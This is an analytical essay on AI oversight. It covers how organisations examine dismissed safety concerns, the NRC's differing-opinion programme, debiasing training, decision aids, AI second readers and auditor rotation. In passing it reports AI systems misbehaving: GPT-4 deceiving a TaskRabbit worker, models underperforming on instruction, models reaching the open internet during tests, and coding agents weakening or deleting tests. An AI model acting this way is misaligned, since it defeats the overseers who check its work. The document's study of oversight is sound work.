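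An organisation that confuses an unnoticed fault with a dismissed warning will choose the wrong remedy. At Anthropic in April, somebody needed to check whether the test machines were connected to the internet, and telling managers to listen better would not have helped. OpenAI's testers had already raised concerns about GPT-4o, so the company would not have been helped by more monitoring of the usual kind.

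### The case for quick dismissal

Nobody can examine everything, and an engineer who spends 10 hours on a weak concern cannot use those hours for a strong one. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week from the monitoring of its internal coding agents.

The break-even calculation leaves this out, because it values an hour of her time at only an hour. Suppose her other safety work saves the company five hours for every hour she puts in. A concern then has to be five times as likely to be true to be worth her time, which raises the threshold from one in 160 to one in 32. Many concerns will fall below that, and she is right to dismiss them.

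But limited attention is also a reason to look for quicker examinations. If a half-hour look catches only 40% of true problems, it is worthwhile when more than one concern in 1,600 is true, or one in 320 if her time is worth five times as much. These thresholds leave out the time needed to follow up whatever looks serious. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, about one in 23,500. On the invented figures, such a search would not be worthwhile at 10 hours a run, but it would be at less than about four minutes a run, and software can work much faster than that. According to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts by September and identified four tests in which its models had reached the open internet.

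Another argument for quick dismissal is that some alarming findings are weak. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make this criticism of research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Excited researchers on those projects collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance.

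Summerfield and colleagues find that many scheming studies also rely on anecdotes, lack hypotheses, proper control conditions and a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their results in exaggerated language. GPT-4 famously deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but fewer people know that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge after researchers instructed them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also see a risk of confirmation bias, because many people who study scheming belong to a close-knit community that already expects powerful AI soon.

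These criticisms are good reasons not to believe a finding yet, but weaker reasons not to examine it. Summerfield and colleagues say they want more rigorous research because they take the risk seriously. The historical example they use also supports examination. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could learn language. He changed his mind after he systematically analysed recordings of Nim's sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

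Weak methods can also wrongly confirm a false concern, and the break-even calculation omits the time this wastes. Suppose this happens with 2% of false concerns and each mistake wastes 500 hours. The threshold then doubles to about 1.2%, or one in 80. If each mistake halted a project and wasted 50,000 hours, the threshold would be 39%, and almost no concern would be worth examining if a single confirmation led to immediate action. It would make sense to repeat the examination before stopping the project. Better control conditions would also help by reducing false confirmations.

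Someone who raises a concern can also be wrong about an AI system's motives but right about the danger. Financial Express quotes Anthropic as finding no evidence that any of the models in its tests was "pursuing a goal of its own". In most cases the models wrongly treated real systems as part of the exercise. A manager who dismissed a report about those tests as another weak claim of scheming might have been right about the scheming, but the test machines would still have been connected to the internet.

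Quick dismissal is easiest to defend when someone has already examined the same concern. If a concern has a 2% chance of being true and an examination that would catch 80% of real problems finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.4%, below the one-in-160 threshold. If the concern is raised again, the manager can then dismiss it without spending another 10 hours on it, unless there is new evidence or the company has changed the agent since the examination.

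## How to handle a concern so that it is examined first

A manager who doubts a concern can still have it examined, as long as the decision to examine it doesn't depend on her opinion. The procedure below keeps the two separate.

1. Log every concern before anyone judges it.
2. Sort concerns by the harm they would mean if true, and only then by plausibility.
3. Write down what evidence would confirm the concern and what would refute it.
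4. Assign an examiner who does not own the decision at stake.
5. Set a deadline.
6. Record the reasons for closing the concern.
7. Let the person who raised it appeal.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, has had a formal procedure for staff who dispute its technical positions since 1980. A critical audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), describes much of what can go wrong.

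### From the log to the appeal

A log entry takes only a few minutes because it needs just a number, a date, the source and a sentence on what may be wrong. Warnings from tests and monitors belong in the log too. Without a log, nobody can say how many concerns the organisation dismissed or how many of those were true. The NRC had this problem in 2000, when only two regional offices and one headquarters office counted informal objections and the agency had no accurate list of formal ones. People usually discover that a log is incomplete when, after an incident, they find an unlogged warning about it in somebody's email.

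Sorting concerns by possible harm instead of plausibility can change which one is examined first. Suppose a colleague is 90% sure that the coding agent mislabels its changes, which would lose the company 20 hours. A reviewer's concern about weakened tests has only a 2% chance of being true, but would lose it 2,000 hours. If an examination confirms 80% of true concerns, examining the labels saves about 14 hours on average and examining the tests saves 32 (all figures invented). A manager who sorts by plausibility starts with the labels and may never reach the tests. Sorting by harm also lets her estimate the harm from weakened tests without first deciding whether she believes the reviewer. But anyone can then move a concern to the front by claiming it could be catastrophic. Possible harm should therefore decide which concerns get a first short look, and what that look finds should help decide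 which get a full examination. The sorting no longer works if nearly every concern has the top harm rating.

For the third step, the reviewer and the examiner might agree to restore and run the last 50 tests the agent deleted or loosened. If the live software fails tests that the company still needs, the concern is true. If every failure comes from a requirement the company has dropped, the concern is probably false. Agreeing on this takes an hour or so, and it stops a sceptical manager from asking for more proof each time some arrives, and a reviewer from rejecting every answer she dislikes. Some concerns are too vague for this at first, as the testers' unease about GPT-4o was, so the examiner has to start by finding out what the person noticed. The step has failed if the criteria change once the results are in, or if the report is about a different question. Only 9 of the 27 NRC employees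 the auditors interviewed believed the agency had directly addressed their issue.

The engineer who configured the agent knows it best, but she would be judging her own work. A former NRC employee told the auditors that the panel reviewing his objection had asked one member to check that member's own calculations. A company can look for this conflict by comparing the examiner's name with the names on the original approval. An outsider needs longer to learn the system, and a small company may have to borrow one from another team. The examiner should be as willing to clear the agent as to fault it, unlike a critic appointed to argue a case.

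An examination without a deadline can have the same effect as a dismissal. In 2000, the NRC's rules normally gave the head of an office seven days to decide after receiving a panel's recommendations, but one took seven months. Another employee's objection had been open for about nine years. Deadlines can lead to rushed work, however, so examiners need a way to get an extension, with written reasons, from someone other than the manager whose decision is in question. Repeated extensions and many closures on the last permitted day are warning signs. A serious concern also calls for protection during the examination. For example, the company could require a person to approve every change the agent makes to a test until the examiner reports.

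"Closed" can mean that an examiner refuted the concern, that she looked and could not tell, or that nobody looked. The log should record which of these happened and what the examiner checked. This takes time, and lawyers may worry that written findings could come up in court. But a reason that would fit any concern, such as "no evidence of a problem", often means that nobody looked hard. If the examiner did find something, the entry should include who will fix it and by when. In one NRC case, an office director accepted a panel's recommendations for improving a programme, but the division director who received them ignored them.

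An appeal should go to someone senior to the manager who closed the concern. Appeals can correct mistakes, and they give the person who raised the concern a reason to keep pursuing it inside the company. To save senior people's time, the company can require anyone who appeals to name a specific error or bring new evidence. A year without appeals is hard to interpret, because people may be satisfied or afraid to appeal. If there are many appeals and none succeeds, someone outside the company should read a few of them.

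### Differing professional opinions at the NRC

A differing professional opinion is an employee's or contractor's formal objection to a position that the NRC has already adopted. A separate "non-concurrence" process covers objections to drafts. The directive in NRC (2023) describes the differing professional opinion procedure before the agency revised it in March 2026.

The employee was expected to try informal discussion first. If that failed, she submitted a form describing the agency's position, her own view, the consequences of not adopting it, and alternatives. She rated the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. None of these ratings concerned how likely she was to be right. A programme manager then screened the form and could reject it, for example if it repeated an old issue without significant new information. He might also bring her together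 with the decision-maker to settle the matter quickly.

If they did not agree, the agency appointed a panel, normally of three people, one of them from a list the employee could supply. Members were not supposed to have authority over her or, as far as possible, to have helped form the disputed position. Before starting its review, the panel agreed with her on a written summary of the issues. The directive required the panel to disregard her qualifications and possible motives, which helps an employee who has a good argument but a poor reputation.

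| Stage | Goal in business days |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Attempt at quick resolution | 10 |
| Appointing the panel | 10 |
| Panel's report | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

The total was about six months. An employee then had 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The agency aimed to resolve an appeal within 77 business days. Contractors could not appeal.

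The panel was independent, but its report was not binding. The head of the office that had issued the disputed document normally made the decision, and might not be independent. Two rules reduced this problem. The decision-maker had to give written reasons, and the employee was to receive the panel's report, so she could see where the two differed. An AI developer that copied this procedure could improve it by having an executive from another department make the decision.

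Few people use the procedure. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, or two to three a year, and judged the process sound. No one knows how often it catches a real error. An internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), recommended that the agency start recording how many hours each case took and which cases made a positive difference.

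The NRC now aims to complete these cases in 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). A new screening tool ranks each case by safety significance, and the staff assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said the reviews would be as thorough as before, but this is unproven. The panel used to have 75 days for its report alone, and the two trials of the new process, which averaged 7.5 days, both concerned drafts.

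### What happens to people who object

In a 2013 survey of NRC staff who had filed formal objections, three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) adds that 63% felt excluded from work activities and 25% thought the agency had passed them over for promotion. Most or all of the staff surveyed had probably objected to drafts.

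People who have lost an argument may blame it for a bad review, but the agency may have had other reasons. The NRC's study of reprisals, released with redactions in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), describes a 2010 audit of this problem. The auditors confirmed that several people's ratings fell right after they objected to a draft, but could not establish that the objection was the cause.

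There is less evidence on differing professional opinions. Utility Dive reports that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of people who had used the process felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. But the NRC blacked out the number of respondents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, which is highly critical of the agency, concedes that there may have been only one.

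The study of reprisals found only about five formal reports in three years. It warns that this low number is not reassuring, because people who fear retaliation may also fear reporting it. In a 2015 survey of all staff, about a third thought that using either process harmed a person's career, and about half did not know. About 62% were willing to use the processes and about 15% were not. Of those who were unwilling, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason, or roughly one employee in eight overall. The share of staff who thought it safe to speak up at the NRC rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, but had not changed significantly since 2009.

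These surveys measure what people believe. Expecting retaliation is enough to keep someone quiet, but an organisation also needs to know whether retaliation happens. It could track the ratings, pay and promotions of everyone who raises a concern for two or three years afterwards, and compare them with those of similar colleagues. If only a few people raise concerns each year, the organisation would need a long time to detect anything but severe retaliation.

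### Checking the dismissals

The company can use the log to estimate how many dismissed concerns were true. Suppose it dismissed 180 concerns last year. It draws 60 of them at random, and examiners who took no part in the original decisions review them. If 3 of the 60 prove true, the estimate is 5%, or about 9 of the 180.

The 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 14%, so the real number could be as low as the 3 already found or as high as about 25. The upper figure is slightly high because the sample covers a third of all the dismissals. But the examiners may miss some true concerns. If they confirm only 80% of them, as in the earlier examples, the best estimate rises to 6.25%, or about 11 concerns.

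Even the bottom of the interval is above one in 160, the threshold at which a 10-hour examination became worthwhile in the earlier example. On those figures, the company has been dismissing concerns too readily. If an examiner's time is worth five times as much, the threshold rises to about 3%, which lies inside the interval, so the sample does not show whether the company has been dismissing concerns too readily.

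Even if none of the 60 proved true, the share of true concerns among all those dismissed could still be nearly 5%, or about 9 concerns. Checking the 60 takes 600 hours, at 10 hours each. A company that cannot spare that time might instead re-examine every dismissed concern with a high harm rating and a small random sample of the rest. It should report the two groups separately, because a combined percentage would not describe either one.

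The examiners should not see why the manager closed a concern until they have reached their own conclusion. Mixing in a few concerns that earlier examiners confirmed would also help, because examiners who know that the manager dismissed every case may expect to find nothing.

### Legal protection and warnings from AI systems

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who reviews routine code might not qualify. The law makes concerns more likely to be logged, but a company could comply and still have the manager who approved the system examine them. When a developer publishes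 its policy for raising concerns, it is useful to check whether the policy specifies who examines a concern, by when, and who hears an appeal.

An AI system may also be the first to notice a problem, as one did in the Anthropic test whose record nobody read. A developer could give its agents a command that files an entry in the same log people use, and examiners could treat these entries like alerts from a monitor. The agent may be wrong, or may have learned that filing a concern gets it out of a difficult task, so examiners should investigate the entry rather than accept it as a finding.

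Test results can change a decision without anyone having to speak up. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Unlike the decision to launch GPT-4o, this one rested on tests that had measured the problem. The decision is weak evidence that OpenAI has become more receptive to concerns in general, because it followed a summer of public incidents with the company's agents, and because a measured failure is much harder to dismiss than an employee's unease.

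### The objection that open channels fill with weak reports

If anyone can raise a concern and someone must look at each one, weak concerns may take up time needed for strong ones. King told Nuclear News that many of the issues in the NRC's two processes were not very significant for safety but had taken a long time to resolve. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) urged the agency to hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them.

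King put the number of cases at the NRC at about ten a year or fewer for both processes together, out of thousands of decisions. This does not prove that an easier channel would stay manageable, because the NRC's was demanding to use and some staff were afraid of it. The inbox at Services Australia, for example, is open to anyone and prone to hoaxes.

Harrison found that the NRC's senior managers broadly agreed on a better approach, which was to accept concerns as openly as before but vary the effort spent on each. A repeated issue with nothing new might get a short written reply, and one reviewer might replace a panel of three. The US air traffic organisation had instead accepted only "serious operational or legal concerns" or substantive flaws in the process. Such a rule saves time, but whoever applies it must judge how serious a concern is before anyone has examined it, and may never learn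 of their mistakes.

On the earlier invented figures, varying the effort would take 500 hours a year, compared with 2,000 for examining every concern fully. A half-hour look at all 200 concerns takes 100 hours, and full examinations of the 40 that seem most serious take 400. The short looks will miss many true problems, so the random check of dismissals should include concerns that received only a short look. Automatic monitors need a different process, since half-hour looks at 500 alerts from one monitor would take 250 hours. Software can log those alerts and group them by cause, and an analyst can then examine a few from each group.

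Views on how much of a burden the weak reports are also depend on a person's role in the process. Harrison collected more than 400 complaints about the NRC's two processes. Staff who had submitted objections complained mostly that the processes were ineffective, while staff who had to decide on the objections complained mostly of inefficiency. Both groups could be right, but the agency's tracking systems held data only on timeliness, so it could not weigh the hours it spent against the errors it caught.

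## Training and decision aids for individual overseers

An organisation can try to improve an individual overseer's performance by training her, changing the order in which she sees information, or giving her prompts, explanations or a second reader. Researchers usually test these measures by counting how many faulty outputs people accept. A lower count may only mean that the overseer has become more willing to reject any output, as can happen when she is told to be more sceptical. The organisation therefore also needs to know her false-alarm rate, which is how often she rejects correct outputs.

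### Warnings and debiasing training

A warning is the cheapest measure, and it may be all that the AI Act's clause on automation bias requires. In the hiring and lending experiment described earlier, people still followed the AI after being warned that it might lead them to discriminate.

People can also learn to recognise a bias without learning to avoid it. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. The video defined three biases, showed actors committing them and suggested remedies. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that invited the same biases, then received practice problems and feedback on their own bias. Immediately afterwards, people who had watched the video were better at recognising the biases (scoring 69 out of 100, against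 59 for the players), but the players showed less bias.

A second experiment used a different game and video about three other biases. The table shows how far people's overall bias scores fell from their level before training.

| | Straight after | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
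| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

In each experiment, about 240 people completed the training and just over 190 completed the follow-up. Confirmation bias, one of the biases in the first experiment, returned faster than bias overall. The game's standardised effect on it fell from 1.09 to 0.58 over the eight weeks, and the video's from 0.38 to 0.26. Everyone received some training, so part of each measured reduction in bias may come from taking a similar test twice. The comparison between game and video is more reliable, though several of the researchers had helped to develop the game.

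Other trials suggest a smaller benefit. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with students. The pooled effect was 0.26, so the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained ones. They rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that adequately tested whether the effects of such training last two weeks or more. Only one of those studies also tested whether the effects carry over to different tasks.

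The best evidence that training carries over comes from *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), in which graduate business students played the game from the first experiment. In an apparently unrelated class, the students also decided whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case was modelled on the Challenger launch, and a careful reading of the data showed that the engine would almost certainly fail. Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not yet played. That is a relative reduction of 19%, although the abstract in some copies of the paper gives 29%. Students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier did not do significantly worse than those trained within the previous 11 days.

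The students had picked their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The trained group scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, but the training effect remained when Sellier and colleagues controlled for this. A harder problem for people who run oversight is that withdrawing was always the right answer, so training that only made people more cautious would have produced the same result. To show a gain in sensitivity, the researchers would have needed to check that trained students still raced in a second version of the case, where the engine was safe.

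Training also seems to reduce bias in professionals, at least briefly. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 40-minute session given to 71 analysts who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and to 118 master's students. Confirmation bias fell in both groups but did not disappear. The study had no untrained comparison group and tested people only immediately before and after the session.

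None of these studies measured how well people detect a machine's faults. General debiasing may make a reviewer look harder for evidence against her first impression, which could raise her d′. Training on the system's particular faults seems more likely to help, because she learns where to look. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching overseers which kinds of error to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output. The coding agent's reviewers could practise on a mix of past changes that weakened a test and changes that properly removed one, and see the correct answer after each.

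Training could also prepare overseers to handle concerns. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, ran pilots with a company, a group of researchers and a university class. Each participant wrote down the risk they considered most critical in an AI application and read it aloud, while the others took notes without commenting. This is good practice in listening to a concern before judging it. However, the pilots were a first test of whether the method is workable, and they do not show that people dismiss fewer true concerns after the exercise.

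### Judging first

Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. They therefore suggest that overseers record a view before seeing the system's recommendation. A radiologist would write down her finding from a scan before opening the AI's. A code reviewer can't practically write every change herself first, but she could read the task and note which files a good solution should change and which tests it should leave alone.

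Judging before seeing the AI's answer protects an overseer from accepting too many AI answers but can lead her to reject too many. In the quiz tournament and the logic experiment described earlier, people answered before they saw the AI's answer, and many then stuck to their own wrong answers. Neither result isolates the effect of the order, but both suggest that committing to an answer early can lead people to wrongly reject the AI's. Judging first is therefore more suitable for overseers who accept too much than for those who reject too much.

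When an overseer makes her own judgement before seeing the AI's, the effect on sensitivity depends on how she combines the two. If she treats a disagreement as a reason to look again, she can use two sources of evidence instead of one. She loses this benefit if she always keeps her first answer or always switches to the AI's, because only one of the judgements then affects her decision.

In either case, the organisation can use the written record of seeded cases to calculate d′ separately for her first and final judgements, and to count how often she switched from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If her final judgements are no better than her first ones, the AI is not helping her.

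### Prompts that force reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think about a decision before they can proceed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, designed three of them for people who take advice from an AI, and found that they reduced over-reliance. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. On average, people who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more, so these designs may be least useful to the overseers who most need help.

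*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts about the plans that language-model tools now draw up before doing a task. The 214 participants worked on writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider how the outcome would change if a key step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither.

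The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Participants still thought the what-if question was more helpful. This preference and the poor ratings in the 2021 study are together a good reason not to choose prompts by asking overseers which they like.

A prompt such as "Why might this be wrong?" is much like a general instruction to be more sceptical, so it will probably just lower the criterion. A question about assumptions could be more useful if the overseer can check the answer. When the coding agent deletes a test because "the feature no longer exists", the reviewer can list that assumption and look for the feature. She will then reject the change only if the feature is still there. Prompts also become less effective with repetition, as approval requests do, so it makes sense to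 keep them for changes that could do serious damage.

### Explanations, confidence scores and limited control

Evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI's decisions reduces over-reliance on it. Buçinca and colleagues observe that explanations do not appear to reduce over-reliance, and that some studies suggest they increase it. They think people seldom examine each explanation and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reaches a more positive conclusion.

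An explanation that leaves some work to the reader may do better than a complete one. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected short texts. An AI suggested solutions with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one, and the partial explanations reduced over-reliance. People could check the answers to both tasks themselves, which may matter more than the length of the explanation, because an explanation that readers can't verify gives them an argument for accepting the output but no evidence.

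A confidence score raises sensitivity only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. In the quiz tournament, the agents' scores were of little use when humans and AI disagreed. Chen and colleagues found that the language models they tested as overseers differed widely in this respect. Google's Gemma 3 gave an average confidence of 91 when it correctly accepted a recommendation and 76 when it wrongly rejected one. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, the averages were 94.9 and 94.4. A person could use Gemma's scores to send its less confident rejections for a second look, but Qwen's scores would be almost no help. An organisation can run this comparison on seeded cases before deciding whether to display the scores.

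Letting people adjust an algorithm is meant to reduce the opposite error, mistaken rejection. Research on algorithm aversion found that people were less averse to an algorithm when they had some control over it. Having control shifts their criterion, since it changes how readily they use the advice. Whether this improves decisions depends on how good the algorithm is.

A tight limit on adjustments also restricts the damage an overseer can do. Suppose a hypothetical hotline investigates calls with a risk score of 70 or more out of 100, workers may move a score by up to 5 points, and 8% of calls are close enough to 70 for such a change to alter the decision. Workers could then change at most 8% of decisions, for better or worse, but they could not get a call investigated if the system had scored it at 20 because of missing data. Any such limit therefore needs a separate way to handle outputs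 that are badly wrong. In code review, the equivalent of limited adjustments is to let reviewers fix small problems themselves, so that they don't reject a working repair over a clumsy variable name.

### Preserving attention and skill

A decision aid can help overseers make one decision but leave them less able to make later ones. Mitchell and colleagues therefore advise designers and employers to treat overseers' attention as scarce and their skill as something that decays without use.

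To save the reviewer's attention, an AI agent should need approval only for actions that call for human judgement. Software can check everything else. The agent can also finish a logical unit of work before presenting it, so the reviewer would see one set of related changes, already checked by software, instead of 40 separate edits to approve. Before an action with serious consequences, the system would stop and require the reviewer to verify something specific, and it might offer several options instead of a single recommendation.

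To preserve their skills, overseers should regularly do the underlying work without AI. A code reviewer, for example, might write and debug some code herself each week. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting people choose whether and when to see the AI's answer, so that they can work unaided. However, an overseer who already distrusts the system could then ignore it.

Employers can watch for signs that attention is failing, such as reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work becomes more complex. A reviewer who misses deliberately planted faults may need a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a change open for longer. Their proposals draw on research into automation and attention, but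 nobody has yet shown that, taken together, they keep overseers of AI agents attentive.

Designers could also help people decide where to look. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their expertise, such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline grades. Overseers who work this way can spend more time on each doubtful case, which could raise their sensitivity there, but they will miss faults where nobody expects them.

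### An AI system as second reader

A language model can read everything as a second reviewer and may catch faults that a human reviewer misses. How much it adds depends on how many of the same faults both miss. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each miss 30% of faults, and the company stops any change that either of them rejects. Together they miss 9% of faults (0.3 × 0.3) if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same ones.

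False alarms add up as well. Suppose each reader also rejects 10% of sound changes.

| | Faults caught | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 10% |
| Two readers with independent errors | 91% | 19% |
| Two readers with identical errors | 70% | 10% |
| One reader with a lower criterion | 82% | 19% |

The last row shows how the first reader would perform alone if she became strict enough to reject 19% of sound changes, as the two readers together do. Being stricter would give her about 12 of the 21 extra points that two independent readers gain, so only the other 9 come from the additional evidence.

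Two readers' misses are unlikely to be fully independent even if the readers never communicate, because some faults are harder than others for everyone. If each reader misses 10% of the obvious faults and 50% of the subtle ones, and there are equal numbers of both, each misses 30% overall. Together they miss 1% of the obvious faults and 25% of the subtle ones, an average of 13% instead of the 9% expected if their misses were independent. If the reader is a copy of the model that wrote the code, the overlap could be much larger, since whatever led the model to make a mistake may also lead it to overlook the mistake.

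Models also tend to favour their own work. Chen and colleagues cite research linking this to the greater familiarity of a model's own outputs. A company should therefore not have an agent's own model approve the agent's changes. Choosing a model from another developer probably helps, but does not guarantee different blind spots. The company can measure the overlap by giving both readers the same 100 seeded faults. If each misses 30, about 9 shared misses would suggest that their errors are independent, while 25 would mean that the second reader adds little.

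The AI reader's judgement may also depend on how the first system describes its work. Chen and colleagues varied the procedural trace, an account of the steps an assistant claims to have taken, while keeping its recommendation and the evidence the same. The models judging the recommendations rejected 39% of the sound ones when there was no trace and 60% when there was a detailed one. Two Claude models from Anthropic changed much less than the three models from other developers.

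Chen and colleagues conclude that traces change the models' criterion (c), the threshold for reporting a fault, but not their sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell faulty work from good. Averaged over the five models, c fell from −0.94 with no trace to −1.58 with the most elaborate one, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. But the models caught nearly every fault whatever the trace, so these averages depend on a few cases. Qwen3-Next's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, and its published values of c imply that it caught every fault in both conditions. With the usual correction for a perfect hit rate, its d′ fell from about 2.2 to about 0.7. It would take a test with harder faults to show whether the model became less able to tell good work from bad or just stricter.

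About 60% of the reasons the models gave for wrongly rejecting work were that they could not tell which option a piece of evidence described. Labelling each piece with its option eliminated that reason and cut Qwen's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%. By the same calculation, its d′ recovered to about 2.0. The models still rejected more sound work as traces grew more detailed, so Chen and colleagues also suggest removing or summarising the trace before the AI reader sees it.

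Those tests had no human overseers. A reviewer who sees the AI reader's verdict first may adopt it and miss whatever the AI missed, so the two should record their decisions separately before either sees the other's. Research did not help either in Recchia and colleagues' study, where a list of AI-written research questions failed to improve participants' answers.

### Choosing measures for two overseers

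A seeded test should come before any choice of remedy. In another invented example, Reviewer D catches 95% of faulty changes but rejects 40% of sound ones, while Reviewer E catches 40% of faulty changes and rejects 2% of sound ones. Their sensitivity is nearly the same (d′ is 1.9 for D and 1.8 for E), but their criteria are far apart (−0.70 for D and 1.15 for E).

Reviewer D rejects too many changes, unless the company considers missed faults serious enough to justify her strictness. She most needs to see what happens to the changes she rejects, through the check on rejections described earlier. The company can also require her to name a fault and show evidence of it before rejecting a change, and let her repair trivial defects herself. Warnings about automation bias and prompts to consider why the agent might be wrong would make her reject even more.

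It would be risky to let her rejections stand only when an AI reader agrees. If the AI reader from the earlier table made errors independently of hers, false alarms would fall from 40% to 4%, but the share of faults caught would drop from 95% to about 67%. It is safer to use the AI reader to decide which of her rejections an engineer should test first.

Reviewer E accepts too many faulty changes. Planting known faults in the changes she reviews, and telling her promptly which ones she missed, would show her what she lets through. She could also write down what a sound change should look like before she opens the agent's version. On risky changes, she should have to list the agent's assumptions and check at least one. The company should also find out whether she has too many changes to read, because reminders to check carefully won't give her more time. Adding an AI reviewer that can reject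 changes on its own would raise the share of faults caught from 40% to 82%, and the share of sound changes rejected from 2% to about 12%, again assuming that her errors and the AI's are independent.

If either reviewer's d′ were close to zero, moving her criterion would only trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse. She would need practice on the agent's typical faults, evidence she can check, or a different role. Until then, somebody else should make the decisions.

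## Rotating auditors and overseers

Even with training and good tools, an overseer can get used to a system. So can an auditor, who periodically checks the system, its overseers and how the organisation handles concerns, rather than approving individual outputs. Audit rotation means replacing the person or firm that audits after a fixed term. It has a long history in financial auditing, and researchers have studied how familiarity affects inspectors of factories and medical-device plants. Nobody appears to have tested rotation on people who oversee AI.

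### What an auditor gains and loses with time

An auditor who examines the same system for years can become less attentive, loyal to the people she audits and reluctant to overturn her own past verdicts. Suppose she audits the coding agent and its reviewers once a year. In her first year, she accepts the engineers' explanation of why the agent needs permission to edit its own tests. By her fifth, she has stopped asking about it and has come to like the engineers. If the explanation turns out to be wrong, she will have to admit that she missed this in every earlier audit.

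In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill describe similar pressures on auditors who check working conditions at factories that supply international brands. They expected returning auditors to focus on areas where they had found problems before and to adopt management's point of view. In bad cases, managers who know an auditor well may feel able to pressure or bribe her. They also cite research in which government inspectors' long relationships with businesses led to milder penalties.

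A newcomer has none of these loyalties, but she also doesn't know which parts of the software the agent tends to break or which internal reports are incomplete. She has to ask the people she is auditing, so for a while she may depend on them more than her predecessor did. An auditor who leaves after a year might depend on them the whole time.

### Factories and medical-device plants

Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited a factory before, according to Toffel's 2015 summary of a study by Short and colleagues. The study covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all done by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, blocked fire exits and pay below the minimum wage. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory and accounted for how many audits it had already had, since factories may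 improve with each one.

Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations. Auditors therefore seem to report more violations when they are experienced but new to the factory. This is encouraging for rotation, because a company can move experienced auditors between sites without replacing them with novices.

The number of reported violations cannot show whether returning auditors overlooked problems (lower sensitivity) or noticed them and let them pass (a higher criterion). Letting some pass may be good judgement. Short and colleagues cite research in which new inspectors reported every violation they found because they couldn't yet tell which were dangerous.

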